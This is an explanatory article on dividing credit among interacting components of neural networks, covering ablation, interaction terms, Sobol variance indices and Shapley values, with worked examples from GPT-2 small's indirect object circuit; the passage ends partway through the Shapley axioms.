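# Apportioning Credit Among Interacting Pathways in a Neural Network

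## What it means to divide credit inside a network

Attribution, in neural network research, means working out how much each input or internal part contributed to an output. It is a basic tool of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does by the computations inside it. Researchers usually disable one part, run the network again and measure how much the output changes. If the parts act independently, these changes together fully account for the output. In a deep network the parts often interact, so the change measured for one part depends on what the others were doing during the measurement.

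*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports a real case in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The researchers studied how the model finishes a prompt like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". They measured the logit difference, which is the model's raw score (logit) for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. It averaged 3.56. The model has twelve MLP layers, which are blocks of neurons. Disabling any single one of the last eleven changed little, but disabling all eleven at once lowered the logit difference to −1.1, meaning the model now scored the wrong name higher.

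A network with two parts shows why interaction makes credit hard to assign. Suppose the score is 3 when parts A and B both work, still 3 when only one works, and 0 when neither does. Disabling one part at a time in the working network doesn't change the score, so each part gets 0 credit and all 3 points go unassigned. Starting with both parts disabled and switching on just one raises the score by 3, so each part gets 3 credit, for a total of 6. Switching them on in turn gives all the credit to whichever comes first. Averaging over the two orders gives each part 1.5, which adds up to 3, though no single experiment on the network yields 1.5. One could also report that either part is enough, without splitting the total.

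These answers are all correct, but they answer different questions. Disabling one part shows what would break if that part failed, while switching one on shows what it can do unaided. Statisticians have a way to divide the variance of an output among its sources, and game theorists have rules for dividing a total fairly. Interpretability researchers often alter a single route through the network and measure what follows, and some authors prefer to report the joint effect separately. Ignoring joint effects is also a choice, as MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris point out in work done mostly at the safety laboratory Redwood Research: "If you aren't measuring interactions, notice that you are assuming they are 0".

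### The residual stream and its paths

GPT-2 is a transformer, the architecture of most current language models. It cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps one running vector for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes these vectors as a residual stream that all layers share. Each layer reads the stream through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back in. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns this sum into logits.

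Attention heads and MLP layers do the adding. An attention head moves information from one token's position to another's. It computes weights over the tokens so far, called the attention pattern, and uses them to mix the vectors it reads at those positions, called the values. An MLP layer works on each position separately and passes the vector through a bank of neurons. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve heads and one MLP layer. Programmers normally write the output of a layer's heads as one stacked vector times one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this equals a sum with one term per head, so it makes sense to treat a single head as a component, meaning a part that an experimenter can alter on its own.

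The additions have a further consequence. Take a model with two attention layers and no MLP layers. Write E for the embedding, U for the unembedding, and H₁ and H₂ for what the heads of each layer compute from the stream. Since each layer keeps what is already there and adds to it, the whole model is a product, and one can multiply it out:

U(1 + H₂)(1 + H₁)E = UE + UH₁E + UH₂E + UH₂H₁E

This is called path expansion, and each term on the right is a path from input to output. UE runs straight from the current token to the logits and can express only which tokens tend to follow which. The two middle terms pass through the heads of one layer, and the last passes through a first-layer head and then a second-layer head. With twelve heads in each layer, there are 169 paths: one direct, 24 through a single head and 144 through two. An edge is a path with a single step, from one component to the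 next. A circuit is a subset of components and edges that researchers consider responsible for some behaviour.

Suppose an experimenter records the attention patterns on one run and forces the model to reuse them on a second. The logits are then a linear function of the tokens and equal the sum of the paths' contributions. Each path has a definite share, but the heads still do not, because some paths run through more than one head. Let P₁ be the contribution of a first-layer head alone, P₂ that of a second-layer head alone, and P₂₁ that of the path through both. Deleting the first head removes P₁ and P₂₁, and deleting the second removes P₂ and P₂₁. P₂₁ is therefore counted in both heads' effects, and there is no arithmetic reason to assign it to one head over the other. Elhage and colleagues measured the combined effect of such two-head paths in a small two-layer model and found it minor,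 though they suspected it would matter more in larger models.

### Where interaction enters

A normal run does not hold the attention patterns fixed, which allows a stronger kind of joint effect. A head's output is its pattern multiplied by its values, and an earlier component can change either factor. If an earlier head changes the values, the two heads behave like one longer head, as in P₂₁. If it changes the queries or keys, the vectors whose match sets the pattern, it changes which positions the later head attends to. Induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it, depend on this second effect. They can find the right position only because a head in an earlier layer has marked each position with the identity of the token before it. The pattern also passes through a softmax, which makes the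 weights sum to one, so more attention to one token means less attention to others.

MLP layers apply a nonlinear function, GeLU, to the sum they read, and Elhage and colleagues point out that this prevents path expansion from continuing through them as it does through attention. For example, suppose an idealised neuron switches on when its input exceeds a threshold, and two heads each add 1 to that input. The neuron needs both heads if the threshold is 1.5, but either head is enough if it is 0.5. The heads write the same vectors in both cases, so inspecting the heads alone cannot reveal which case holds.

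Layer normalisation also makes components interact, though this is easier to overlook. Before each read, the model centres the stream vector and divides it by its size. Elhage and colleagues treat this as a variable reweighting of all the paths through that point, since a component that adds a large vector shrinks the contributions of all the others. For example, ignoring the centring, suppose the stream holds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the answer's direction, and two heads each add 1 in the answer's direction. After the division, the vector's length in that direction is 0.71 with one head present and 0.89 with both. The second head adds less than 0.2, although neither head reads from the other.

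### Ablation and the coalition score

To measure any of this, researchers have to take components out. Ablation means replacing a component's activation, the vector it outputs, with something that lacks the information under study. The common replacements are these:

- Zero ablation inserts a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation inserts the component's average activation over a set of prompts.
- Resample ablation inserts the activation that the component had on another prompt.
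- Noise ablation inserts a random draw from a fixed distribution.
- Fitted-constant ablation inserts one constant vector, tuned to hurt the score as little as possible.

Resample ablation needs a clean prompt, which shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, an altered version that supplies the replacement activations. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the experiment detects only what differs between the two. If the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", activations from "The Louvre is in" help identify the components that process the landmark, while activations from an Italian version help identify those that process the language. The experiment misses components that treat both prompts alike, even if the behaviour depends heavily on them.

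Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average. They computed the averages over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so the replacement kept information about the grammar but not about which name played which role. Replacing outputs with zeros had given them noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on the average activation as a constant offset. How much the result depends on the choice of replacement is a separate question.

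After choosing a replacement for ablated activity, an experimenter can score any set S of components. The coalition score v(S) is the behaviour's score when the components in S keep their clean activity and the rest are ablated. "Coalition" comes from cooperative game theory, where v assigns a payoff to every group of players. Here, the players can be any components the experimenter can ablate. *ProxySPEX* (2025), for example, treats attention heads of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as players in a multiple-choice history test. If N is the full set of players, v(N) is the score of the intact model, and v(∅) is the score with every player ablated, which need not be zero.

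The notation leaves some decisions unstated. One is what replaces a removed component. Another is which components count as players, since any component left off the list keeps running in every coalition and responds to its inputs. Wang and colleagues rate a circuit by the average logit difference with everything outside it knocked out, which is a coalition score, but they treat only attention heads as removable, so the MLP layers of the opening example stay on throughout. A third decision is whether v measures success or error. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) score coalitions by a loss, where lower is better, which reverses the signs in the formula that follows.

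### Interaction terms and their sign

For two components i and j, the interaction term compares what they achieve together with what each achieves alone:

m(ij) = v(ij) − v(i) − v(j) + v(∅)

The last term is there because v(i) and v(j) each include the baseline v(∅), so subtracting both removes it one time too many. For parts A and B above, the formula gives 3 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −3. For the two heads with fixed attention patterns and zero ablation, the four scores are D, D + P₁, D + P₂ and D + P₁ + P₂ + P₂₁, where D is the direct path. The formula then returns exactly P₂₁, so the interaction term is the path that runs through both heads. In a full model, softmax, GeLU and normalisation break this equality, but the formula still applies because it uses only the four scores.

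Larger groups follow the same pattern of alternating signs. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, give the general form:

m(S) = Σ over all T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

For three components, m is the score of the trio, minus the scores of the three pairs, plus the scores of the three single components, minus the baseline. Mathematicians call m the Möbius transform of the score function v, and game theorists call its values Harsanyi dividends. Adding up m over every subset of S, including S itself, gives v(S). In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) note that m is the only measure with this property, and they describe m(S) as the contribution of S that can't be attributed to any of its subgroups. Because the transform keeps all the information in v, it needs a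 score for every subset. *Learning to Understand* (2024) says this generally takes 2ⁿ runs of the model for n parts, one for each way of masking them. For 26 components, that is about 67 million runs per input.

From here on, a positive interaction term means synergy, where parts achieve more together than the sum of what they achieve alone, and a negative one means redundancy, where they achieve less, typically because they duplicate each other. Aghilar and colleagues describe this as the usual reading of signed pair scores, and *A Characterized Softmax for Distributing Standing Across Multiple Affiliations* (2026) also adopts it. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) reads the sign differently. It computes dividends for pairs of attention heads in the first layers of GPT-2 and BERT, finds them all positive, and takes the high, nearly uniform values in BERT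 as a sign of redundancy. Under that study's approximation, the pair term equals the mutual information between two heads, so a large value means that the heads carry the same information. That reading is valid, but a reader who applied the usual convention to these results would mistake redundancy for synergy.

The sign also needs care when the experiment starts from an intact model, as most do. Let dᵢ be the damage from ablating i alone, v(N) − v(N∖i), and let dᵢⱼ be the damage from ablating both. The interaction of i and j with every other component present is

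v(N) − v(N∖i) − v(N∖j) + v(N∖ij) = dᵢ + dⱼ − dᵢⱼ

If the joint damage exceeds the sum of the single damages, this number is negative, and the pair is redundant. Each component can compensate for the loss of the other, so the first removal does little damage and the second exposes the loss. Many people expect the opposite sign, because two removals that do more harm together than separately sound like a synergy, but any synergy here is between the removals. When the components themselves are synergistic, removing one already ruins what they do together, so removing the second does less further damage than it would alone.

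MacLeod and colleagues recommend this comparison as a check on a whole group that takes little compute. If ablating a set of heads together causes a loss equal to the sum of the losses from ablating each one alone, either the heads do not interact or their interactions cancel. Ablating the eleven MLP layers of GPT-2 small together lowers the logit difference by about 4.7 points. If the small losses from ablating each layer alone do not sum to that figure, the layers interact. If they sum to less, the group is redundant on balance.

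Fumagalli and colleagues define m(ij) with all other players absent. The interaction measured in the intact model equals m(ij) plus the terms of every larger group that contains both i and j, so the two can differ. Suppose a model has three interchangeable copies of a part, any one of which yields a score of 1. Each pair has an interaction term of −1. But the measured interaction of any pair in the intact model is 0, because ablating both copies leaves the third running and doesn't change the score. The trio's term is +1, which offsets the excess subtracted by the three pair terms. The words synergy and redundancy therefore fit pairs best. For a trio, the sign only shows whether the score is above or below the sum of the terms for its members and pairs, and it can be positive even when the group is entirely redundant.

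### Four small functions

Arguments about credit are quicker with examples small enough to check by hand. Each row below lists the coalition scores for two parts, A and B, each of which can be on or off.

| Function | Neither on | A only | B only | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The pair formula gives 0, +1, −1 and −2 in turn. The vocabulary fits the last value poorly, because the parts of an XOR cancel each other and neither substitutes for the other.

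The first three functions have counterparts in language models. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that AND describes components in series, such as a head that depends on an earlier head, and that OR describes components in parallel, such as a head with a backup. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) decompose whole circuits into AND, OR and additive (ADDER) gates. They found that OR gates typically join backup routes for the same function, while AND gates often join routes for different functions that the behaviour needs at once. XOR is included instead because the effect of one part changes sign with the state of the other, so a single number for either part is hard even to interpret.

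### The indirect object task

Indirect object identification, or IOI, is the task from the opening example. A sentence introduces two people, repeats the name of one as the giver, and stops just before the receiver's name. The right completion is the name that has appeared only once. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from fifteen templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small assigned a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

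Researchers still use the task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists it among the studies that extended circuit research to language models. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it again on the same model, GPT-2 small, in part because the answer is a single token and the prompts vary in controlled ways. The model is tiny by present standards, but that hardly matters for comparing methods, and it helps that so many people have examined the same few heads.

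Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven groups. In the table, 9.6 stands for head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero, and the roles refer to the sentence about Mary and John.

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy the first "John" onto the token after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
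| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition, using the mark left by the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry that signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying when the name movers are knocked out |
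| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the score of the name they attend to |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for subject, the repeated name. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 are weaker members of their groups, with attention patterns that Wang and colleagues call fuzzy.

This circuit contains most of the difficulties of dividing credit. The previous-token heads affect the answer through the induction heads, which work through the S-inhibition heads, which work through the name movers, so that part of the circuit resembles a chain of ANDs. The duplicate-token and induction heads deliver much the same signal by different routes. The name movers and their backups are close to an OR, because knocking out all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%. The negative name movers reduce the logit difference, and patching their direct path to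 the output raises it, so a method that divides the 3.56-point difference among the heads must allow negative credit.

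## The first view: divide the variance of the output

Negative credit is hard to report as a share of a whole. One response is to divide the variance of the score instead of the score itself, since a variance can't be negative. Engineers have long done this for simulations with uncertain inputs. They vary all the inputs together and measure how much of the output's variance each one accounts for. Iooss and Prieur explain in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) that the results can show which input's uncertainty is most worth reducing and which inputs can be fixed without any loss.

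Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) applied the method to neural networks in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, using the regions of an image as the inputs. They did so because hiding one region at a time misses joint effects.

### Splitting a variance

Suppose an output Y depends on d factors, X₁ to X_d, which vary independently of each other. The Hoeffding–Sobol decomposition writes Y as a sum with one term for each group of factors, starting from the smallest groups:

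g(∅) = E[Y]

g(i) = E[Y | Xᵢ] − g(∅)

g(ij) = E[Y | Xᵢ, Xⱼ] − g(i) − g(j) − g(∅)

The terms for larger groups follow the same pattern. E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average of Y when Xᵢ has a known value and the other factors vary, so each term is what a group of factors predicts beyond what its subgroups predict. This is the interaction formula from the previous section, with conditional averages in place of coalition scores.

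The terms are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two different terms averages to zero. Averaging a term over any one of its own factors gives zero, because the construction has already subtracted everything the remaining factors predict. Two different terms involve different groups of factors, so at least one factor belongs to one group and not the other. Averaging the product over that factor first gives zero. This step is valid because the factors are independent, so fixing the others does not change how that one varies.

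With the cross terms gone, the variances add up. If σ²(S) is the variance of the term for group S, then Var(Y) is the sum of σ²(S) over all non-empty groups. Elie-Dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps (2021), in *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis*, point out that this makes 2^d − 1 numbers, too many to compute or to read when d is large. Analysts usually report one of these summaries:

- The first-order Sobol index of factor i is σ²(i) / Var(Y), the share of variance due to that factor alone.
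- The group index of S adds up σ² for S and all its subgroups. It equals Var(E[Y | X_S]) / Var(Y), the share that one could predict from the factors in S.
- The total Sobol index of factor i adds up σ² for every group that contains i. It equals the variance that remains, on average, when every factor except i has a known value, again divided by Var(Y).

A factor's total index minus its first-order index is the share of variance due to its interactions with other factors. Fel and colleagues give the example of a cat photograph in which the ear tufts affected the classifier's output only in combination with an eye.

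Estimating a total index takes surprisingly little work. Fel and colleagues use an estimator that Michiel Jansen published in 1999. Draw N random settings of all the factors and call them A, then draw a second independent set B. For factor i, make a copy C of A in which only the values of factor i come from B. Run the model on all of them and compute

total index of i ≈ (1/2N) · Σ (f(Aₖ) − f(Cₖ))² / Var(Y), with k running over the N settings.

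The paired runs differ only in factor i. Half the mean squared difference between two independent draws equals the variance of their distribution, so comparing the paired runs gives the variance that remains when every other factor is fixed. B and C share only factor i, so comparing them gives the variance that remains when factor i is fixed, and subtracting that from the total variance gives the first-order index. Computing both sets of indices takes N(d + 2) runs. Fel and colleagues divided each image into 121 regions and used N = 32, for 3,936 runs. With the same N, the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit would need 896 runs, compared with 67 million to score every coalition. However, this method gives only two numbers per head and doesn't show which heads interact with each other.

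### Random masks

To apply this to components of a network, let the factors be switches. Each component is on or off, a fair coin decides which, and Y is the coalition score v of the components that are on. The decomposition then takes a simple form. Write zᵢ = +1 if component i is on and −1 if it is off. Any score function v is a weighted sum of products of the z's, one product for each group of components:

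v = Σ over all S of c(S) · (product of zᵢ for i in S)

The weights c(S) are the Fourier coefficients of v. Under fair coins, every product except the empty one has mean 0 and variance 1, and no two of them are correlated. So σ²(S) is c(S)², and the squared coefficients of the non-empty groups sum to the variance of v.

The total variance of component i is a quarter of its mean squared marginal effect. When all the other switches are fixed, turning component i on changes the score by its marginal effect, Δ. The score therefore takes two values Δ apart, each with probability one half, so its variance is Δ²/4. Averaging this variance over the settings of the other switches gives the total variance.

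The four small functions of the previous section give these shares:

| Function | Variance | First-order, each part | Interaction | Total, each part | Sum of totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| AND | 3/16 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| OR | 3/16 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| XOR | 1/4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

AND and OR have identical variance shares. Their pair coefficients are +1/4 and −1/4, and squaring removes the sign, so we can tell from a variance share that two parts interact but not whether they are synergistic or redundant. This is a serious limitation for someone who wants to know whether a head has a backup. Fel and colleagues recover part of the missing sign information by hiding each region separately and checking whether the score falls or rises, which gives a sign for each region but not for the interactions.

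The shares also depend on how often the switches are on. If each part stays on 90% of the time, the interaction accounts for about 5% of the variance in an AND and about 82% in an OR. Losing either part is enough to change the score in an AND, so most of the variance belongs to single parts. The score in an OR changes only when both parts are off at once, so most of the variance belongs to the interaction. Fel and colleagues saw a similar effect in practice when they applied their Sobol method to film reviews, with words as the factors. They tested each explanation by deleting the words it ranked highest and tracking the prediction, where a lower score is better. On BERT, a language model, the Sobol method scored 0.598 at best with masks that removed half the words, and 0.527 with masks that removed far fewer. Ranking words by deleting them one at a time scored 0.531.

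### Sharing out the interactions

The last column of the table exceeds 1 whenever the parts interact, because a total index counts each interaction in full for every member of the group. The variance from a two-way interaction is therefore counted twice, and from a three-way interaction three times. First-order indices leave interactions out, so they sum to less than 1. Neither set divides the variance, although either can be the right thing to report. For example, a total index near zero means that a factor does not matter in any combination, which a first-order index can't establish.

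Art Owen proposed a compromise in 2014 that does divide the variance. It applies the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a total (the next section covers its axioms), to the group indices. When the factors are independent, this splits each interaction's variance equally among the factors in its group.

Shapley effect of i = Σ over all S containing i of σ²(S) / (|S| · Var(Y))

These effects are never negative and always sum to 1. Iooss and Prieur show that, for independent factors, each one lies between the factor's first-order and total indices. They add that the effects can identify factors that are safe to fix but are less suited to choosing which factor's value to determine first, because they mix a factor's own contribution with its part in interactions. In all four small functions, each part has a Shapley effect of exactly 1/2, so the effects do not distinguish an XOR,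 where neither part alone does anything predictable, from a plain sum.

### Variance over masks and variance over prompts

So far the prompt has stayed fixed while the masks varied. One could instead leave the network intact, run it on many prompts, and ask which components account for the differences in score between them. The two methods can give completely different results. Suppose a head adds 3 points to the logit difference on every prompt. It may be the most important head in the model when the masks vary, but it accounts for none of the variance over prompts because its contribution never changes. Variance over prompts therefore cannot explain why the logit difference in the indirect object task averages 3.56. It can only help explain why some sentences score higher than others.

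An experimenter can also randomise both the masks and the prompt. The choice of prompt is independent of the masks, so it can be another factor in the decomposition. The first-order index of a head's mask then reflects the head's average effect, and the interaction between mask and prompt reflects how much that effect varies across prompts.

### What correlation breaks

Unlike masks, which the experimenter makes independent, activations recorded over a set of prompts are dependent, because all the components process the same prompt and later ones take the outputs of earlier ones as input. The terms of the decomposition are then no longer orthogonal, and their variances no longer add up to the variance of the output. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, note that the decomposition is also no longer unique, so an index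 is no longer a percentage of variance explained. Elie-Dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps add that the first-order effects can sum to more than the whole variance, and the total effects to less.

Iooss and Prieur work out a case where all of this is visible. The output is simply Y = X₁. A second input X₂ plays no part in the model but has correlation ρ with X₁, and both follow a standard normal distribution. With ρ = 0.9 the indices are these:

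| Index | Formula for X₁ | Value | Formula for X₂ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 1 | 1 | ρ² | 0.81 |
| Total | 1 − ρ² | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley effect | 1 − ρ²/2 | 0.595 | ρ²/2 | 0.405 |

The first-order indices sum to 1.81 and the totals to 0.19. This leaves 1 − 1.81 = −0.81 for the interaction, a negative share of variance in a model with no interaction. The Shapley effects still sum to 1, which is why many analysts prefer them for correlated inputs, but they give two fifths of the credit to an input that does nothing. Foucault, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2023), in *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, report that specialists sometimes call this "Shapley's joke". They test an alternative, the proportional marginal effects, which gives such an input zero. Monteiro and colleagues point out that Shapley effects also can't separate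 an interaction in the model from a dependence among its inputs.

This matters a good deal for circuits. In the indirect object task, several heads signal that a name has occurred twice. Suppose another head computed the same signal but no later component used it. Over natural prompts, its activity would track the score nearly as well as the activity of the heads whose signal is used, so the Shapley effects would give it credit. Only an intervention can show that the extra head doesn't affect the score.

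*On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach to a network's input features. It credits an independent source of noise behind each feature, rather than the feature as observed. In the paper's example of a relay race, a runner who receives the baton late is responsible only for the time lost after that. The method needs a causal graph of the features with no hidden common causes. It would not carry over easily to attention heads, because a head computes a fixed function of its input and adds no noise of its own, so all the credit would go back to the prompt.

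### A signed version at a single input

Sobol indices are averages of squares, which is how they lose the sign. If one stops before squaring, each term has a definite signed value at a particular input. *Generalized Wick Decompositions* (MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, 2023) gives a decomposition of this kind that also allows for correlated inputs. For a function of two inputs, evaluated at x₀ and y₀, it has four terms:

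- The baseline is the average of f when x and y come from their joint distribution.
- The term for x₀ is the average of f(x₀, y) over y, minus the average of f when x and y come from separate, independent draws.
- The term for y₀ is the same with the roles exchanged.
- The interaction is whatever remains of f(x₀, y₀). The authors call it the generalised Wick product.

The product f = xy shows how this works. Let x have mean μ, let y have mean ν, and let their covariance be c. The baseline is μν + c. The term for x₀ is ν(x₀ − μ), and the term for y₀ is μ(y₀ − ν). Subtracting all three from x₀y₀ leaves

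(x₀ − μ)(y₀ − ν) − c

The first part is large when both inputs are unusual in the same direction. The second part subtracts the amount that is normal for the distribution. MacLeod and colleagues describe the result as how much more "together" the two values are than you would expect from the covariance.

With μ = ν = 1 and c = 0.5, the input (3, 3) gives f = 9, which splits into a baseline of 1.5, two single terms of 2 each, and an interaction of 3.5. The input (3, 0) gives f = 0, which splits into the same baseline of 1.5, single terms of 2 and −1, and an interaction of −2.5. No average of squares would show this change in the interaction's sign.

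When x and y are independent, c is zero and these terms are exactly the Hoeffding–Sobol terms at that input. When x and y are correlated, the terms still add up to f, so they still give a signed account of one input. MacLeod and colleagues prove that the interaction also still averages to zero over the joint distribution. But the single terms now correlate with each other, so their variances no longer sum to the variance of f.

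The average counterpart is the generalised cumulant product. For two inputs it is

K(X, Y) = (average of f with x and y drawn jointly) − (average of f with x and y drawn separately)

For f = xy, K is the ordinary covariance, so MacLeod and colleagues call it the generalised covariance. With three inputs, there are five ways to choose which are drawn together, each with its own term. To apply K to a network, one treats two routes through it as if each had its own prompt, then compares runs where the two prompts are the same with runs where they differ. MacLeod and colleagues interpret the experiment on name movers and their backups as a rough estimate of K between the inputs to the two groups of heads, and the estimate is large. It is rough because Wang and colleagues resampled one group and knocked out the other.

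K is nonzero only when the function combines its inputs non-additively and the inputs also vary together. It is therefore zero for any additive function, however correlated the inputs, and for f = xy with independent inputs, even though the Sobol interaction there is positive. Both conditions usually hold in a trained network, so K is reasonable to measure there, but a value of zero does not show that two routes work separately.

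### Swapping and zeroing in GPT-2 small

The fullest application of variance indices to the inside of a language model is *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026), which introduces Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition. It divides GPT-2 small into 24 groups, one for the attention heads of each layer and one for each MLP layer. The score is the logit difference. Each experiment alters one group's output at the last token of the prompt, once by a swap, which is resample ablation from a prompt called the donor, and once by zero ablation. Both results go into Jansen's formula:

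swap index = average of (Y − Y_swap)² / (2 · Var(Y))

zero index = average of (Y − Y_zero)² / (2 · Var(Y))

The variance in the denominator is over prompts. The donor is one of the ten prompts most similar in score and in each layer's direct contribution to the logits, which should keep the swapped activation close to its normal range. Guo and colleagues subtract the zero index from the swap index. A positive difference means wrong content does more damage than no content, and they call such a group a content channel. A negative difference means the group mainly has to be present.

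The experiments used 500 matched pairs for each of three tasks: recalling facts, indirect object identification, and continuing a repeated sequence. On factual recall, MLP 0, the first MLP layer, had the highest swap index of the 24 groups, at 0.181, about four times the next score. Three standard methods ranked it much lower: ninth by zero ablation, eleventh by direct contribution to the logits, and thirteenth by a gradient-based method called AtP\*. In one case, a donor prompt about Cologne Carnival moved the right answer to "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" from first place to 95th. The swap index for MLP 0 varied widely across 22 kinds of fact, reaching 0.93 for one kind but staying at 0.10 or below for half of them.

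The pattern reversed on the indirect object task. Attention layers 9 and 10 had the largest positive differences, at 0.446 and 0.237, and MLP 0 had a negative difference. Those two attention layers contain all three name movers, so the index is consistent with the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by other means.

The donor experiment is the most informative part of the study. Guo and colleagues chose 47 subjects that appear in at least three kinds of fact and built 141 pairs for each condition. When the donor differed in both subject and relation, swapping MLP 0 gave an index of 0.214. The index fell to 0.081 when the donor had the same relation but another subject, and only to 0.172 when it had the same subject but another relation. So at the last token, MLP 0 seems to carry mostly information about which relation the sentence expresses. Attention layer 9 showed the opposite pattern.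 Its index fell from 0.067 to 0.014 when the subject matched and hardly changed when the relation matched. These comparisons don't depend on reading the index as a share of variance, since they use the same measurement under different donors.

The contrast between swapping and zeroing is less secure. The mean squared difference between two independent draws is twice their variance, whereas the mean squared difference between a draw and its own mean equals the variance. If the score responds about linearly, a swap index will therefore be about twice the mean-ablation index for any group whose content varies. Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison with mean ablation and took the positive differences as support, but this factor of two would produce positive differences anyway. Their values for MLP 0 were 0.170 and 0.103.

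MLP 0's jump in rank may also come from squaring. Mean ablation, scored by the squared formula, ranked MLP 0 first too, and the study describes this as matching the zero ranking. But the zero-ablation baseline in the study's pruning test averages signed drops in the score. If the baseline that ranked MLP 0 ninth does the same, much of the gap could come from this difference in scoring, because a group's effects cancel out in a signed average when it helps on some prompts and hurts on others.

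That pruning test kept only the top-ranked groups and zeroed the rest at the last token. Keeping the two best groups by swap index gave 70.0% accuracy on factual recall, compared with 57.4% for the two best by zero ablation and 91.2% for the intact model. With four groups, the zero-ablation ranking did slightly better, and with eight, the two rankings gave nearly equal accuracy.

Guo and colleagues treat any index above 1 as a warning that the intervention has pushed the model outside its normal range, and they exclude the group. The index exceeded 1 in 3 of the 72 combinations of group and task, all in the first layer. This rule is sensible for swaps but has little basis for zeroing. The bound of 1 comes from Sobol's setting, in which one redraws a factor independently, and zeroing is not a redraw. For example, if a component adds 3 points on every prompt in a task where the score has variance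 1, its zero index would be 4.5 simply because zeroing removes that constant contribution.

A further difficulty is that a group's index includes effects that pass through other groups. In Sobol's setting, the other factors keep their values when one changes, but in GPT-2 the later groups recompute their outputs after a swap. When Guo and colleagues held the late layers at their clean outputs, 82% of the variance caused by swapping MLP 0 disappeared. Most of MLP 0's measured effect therefore passes through other groups, whose own indices may count it again.

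The method also doesn't estimate interactions separately. Both indices are total indices, so each combines a group's own effect with all the interactions it takes part in, and the study computes neither first-order indices nor scores for pairs. Scores for pairs would not be hard to add. For independent factors i and j, the total index of i plus that of j, minus the total index for changing both together, equals the share of variance from all interactions that include both. With 24 groups, this would take one additional joint swap for each of the 276 pairs.

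## The second view: divide a total by axioms

Variance shares show how much a score varies with each component, but not how much of the score each component contributes. To divide the 3.56-point logit difference in the indirect object task, a researcher needs shares that are measured in logits, can be negative, and add up to the total. Game theorists faced the same problem when dividing a group's joint profit. They listed the properties an acceptable division should have, then worked out which divisions have them all. If only one does, anyone who accepts the properties must also accept that division.

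### The Shapley value and its four axioms

Lloyd Shapley introduced the best-known division in 1953. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". To compute it for a network, ablate every component, restore the components one at a time in a random order, and record how much the score changes when component i comes back. The Shapley value of i is the average of this change over all possible orders. For n components,

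φ(i) = Σ over all T without i of [v(T ∪ i) − v(T)] / (n · C(n − 1, |T|))

Here C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of sets of the same size as T that exclude i. Every size gets the same total weight, because component i is equally likely to be restored at any position in the order.

The usual list of axioms has four entries:

- Efficiency: the credits sum to v(N) − v(∅), the difference between the intact score and the fully ablated one.
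- Symmetry: two players get equal credit if they add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them.
- Dummy: a player that adds nothing to any coalition gets 0.
- Linearity: if a score is a weighted sum of two other scores, its credits are the same weighted sum of their credits.

The entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives Shapley's original list of only three axioms. His efficiency axiom required the credits within any group T that contains all the players who matter to sum to v(T). Adding a dummy to such a group doesn't change the score, so the sum of credits doesn't change either, and the dummy must get 0.

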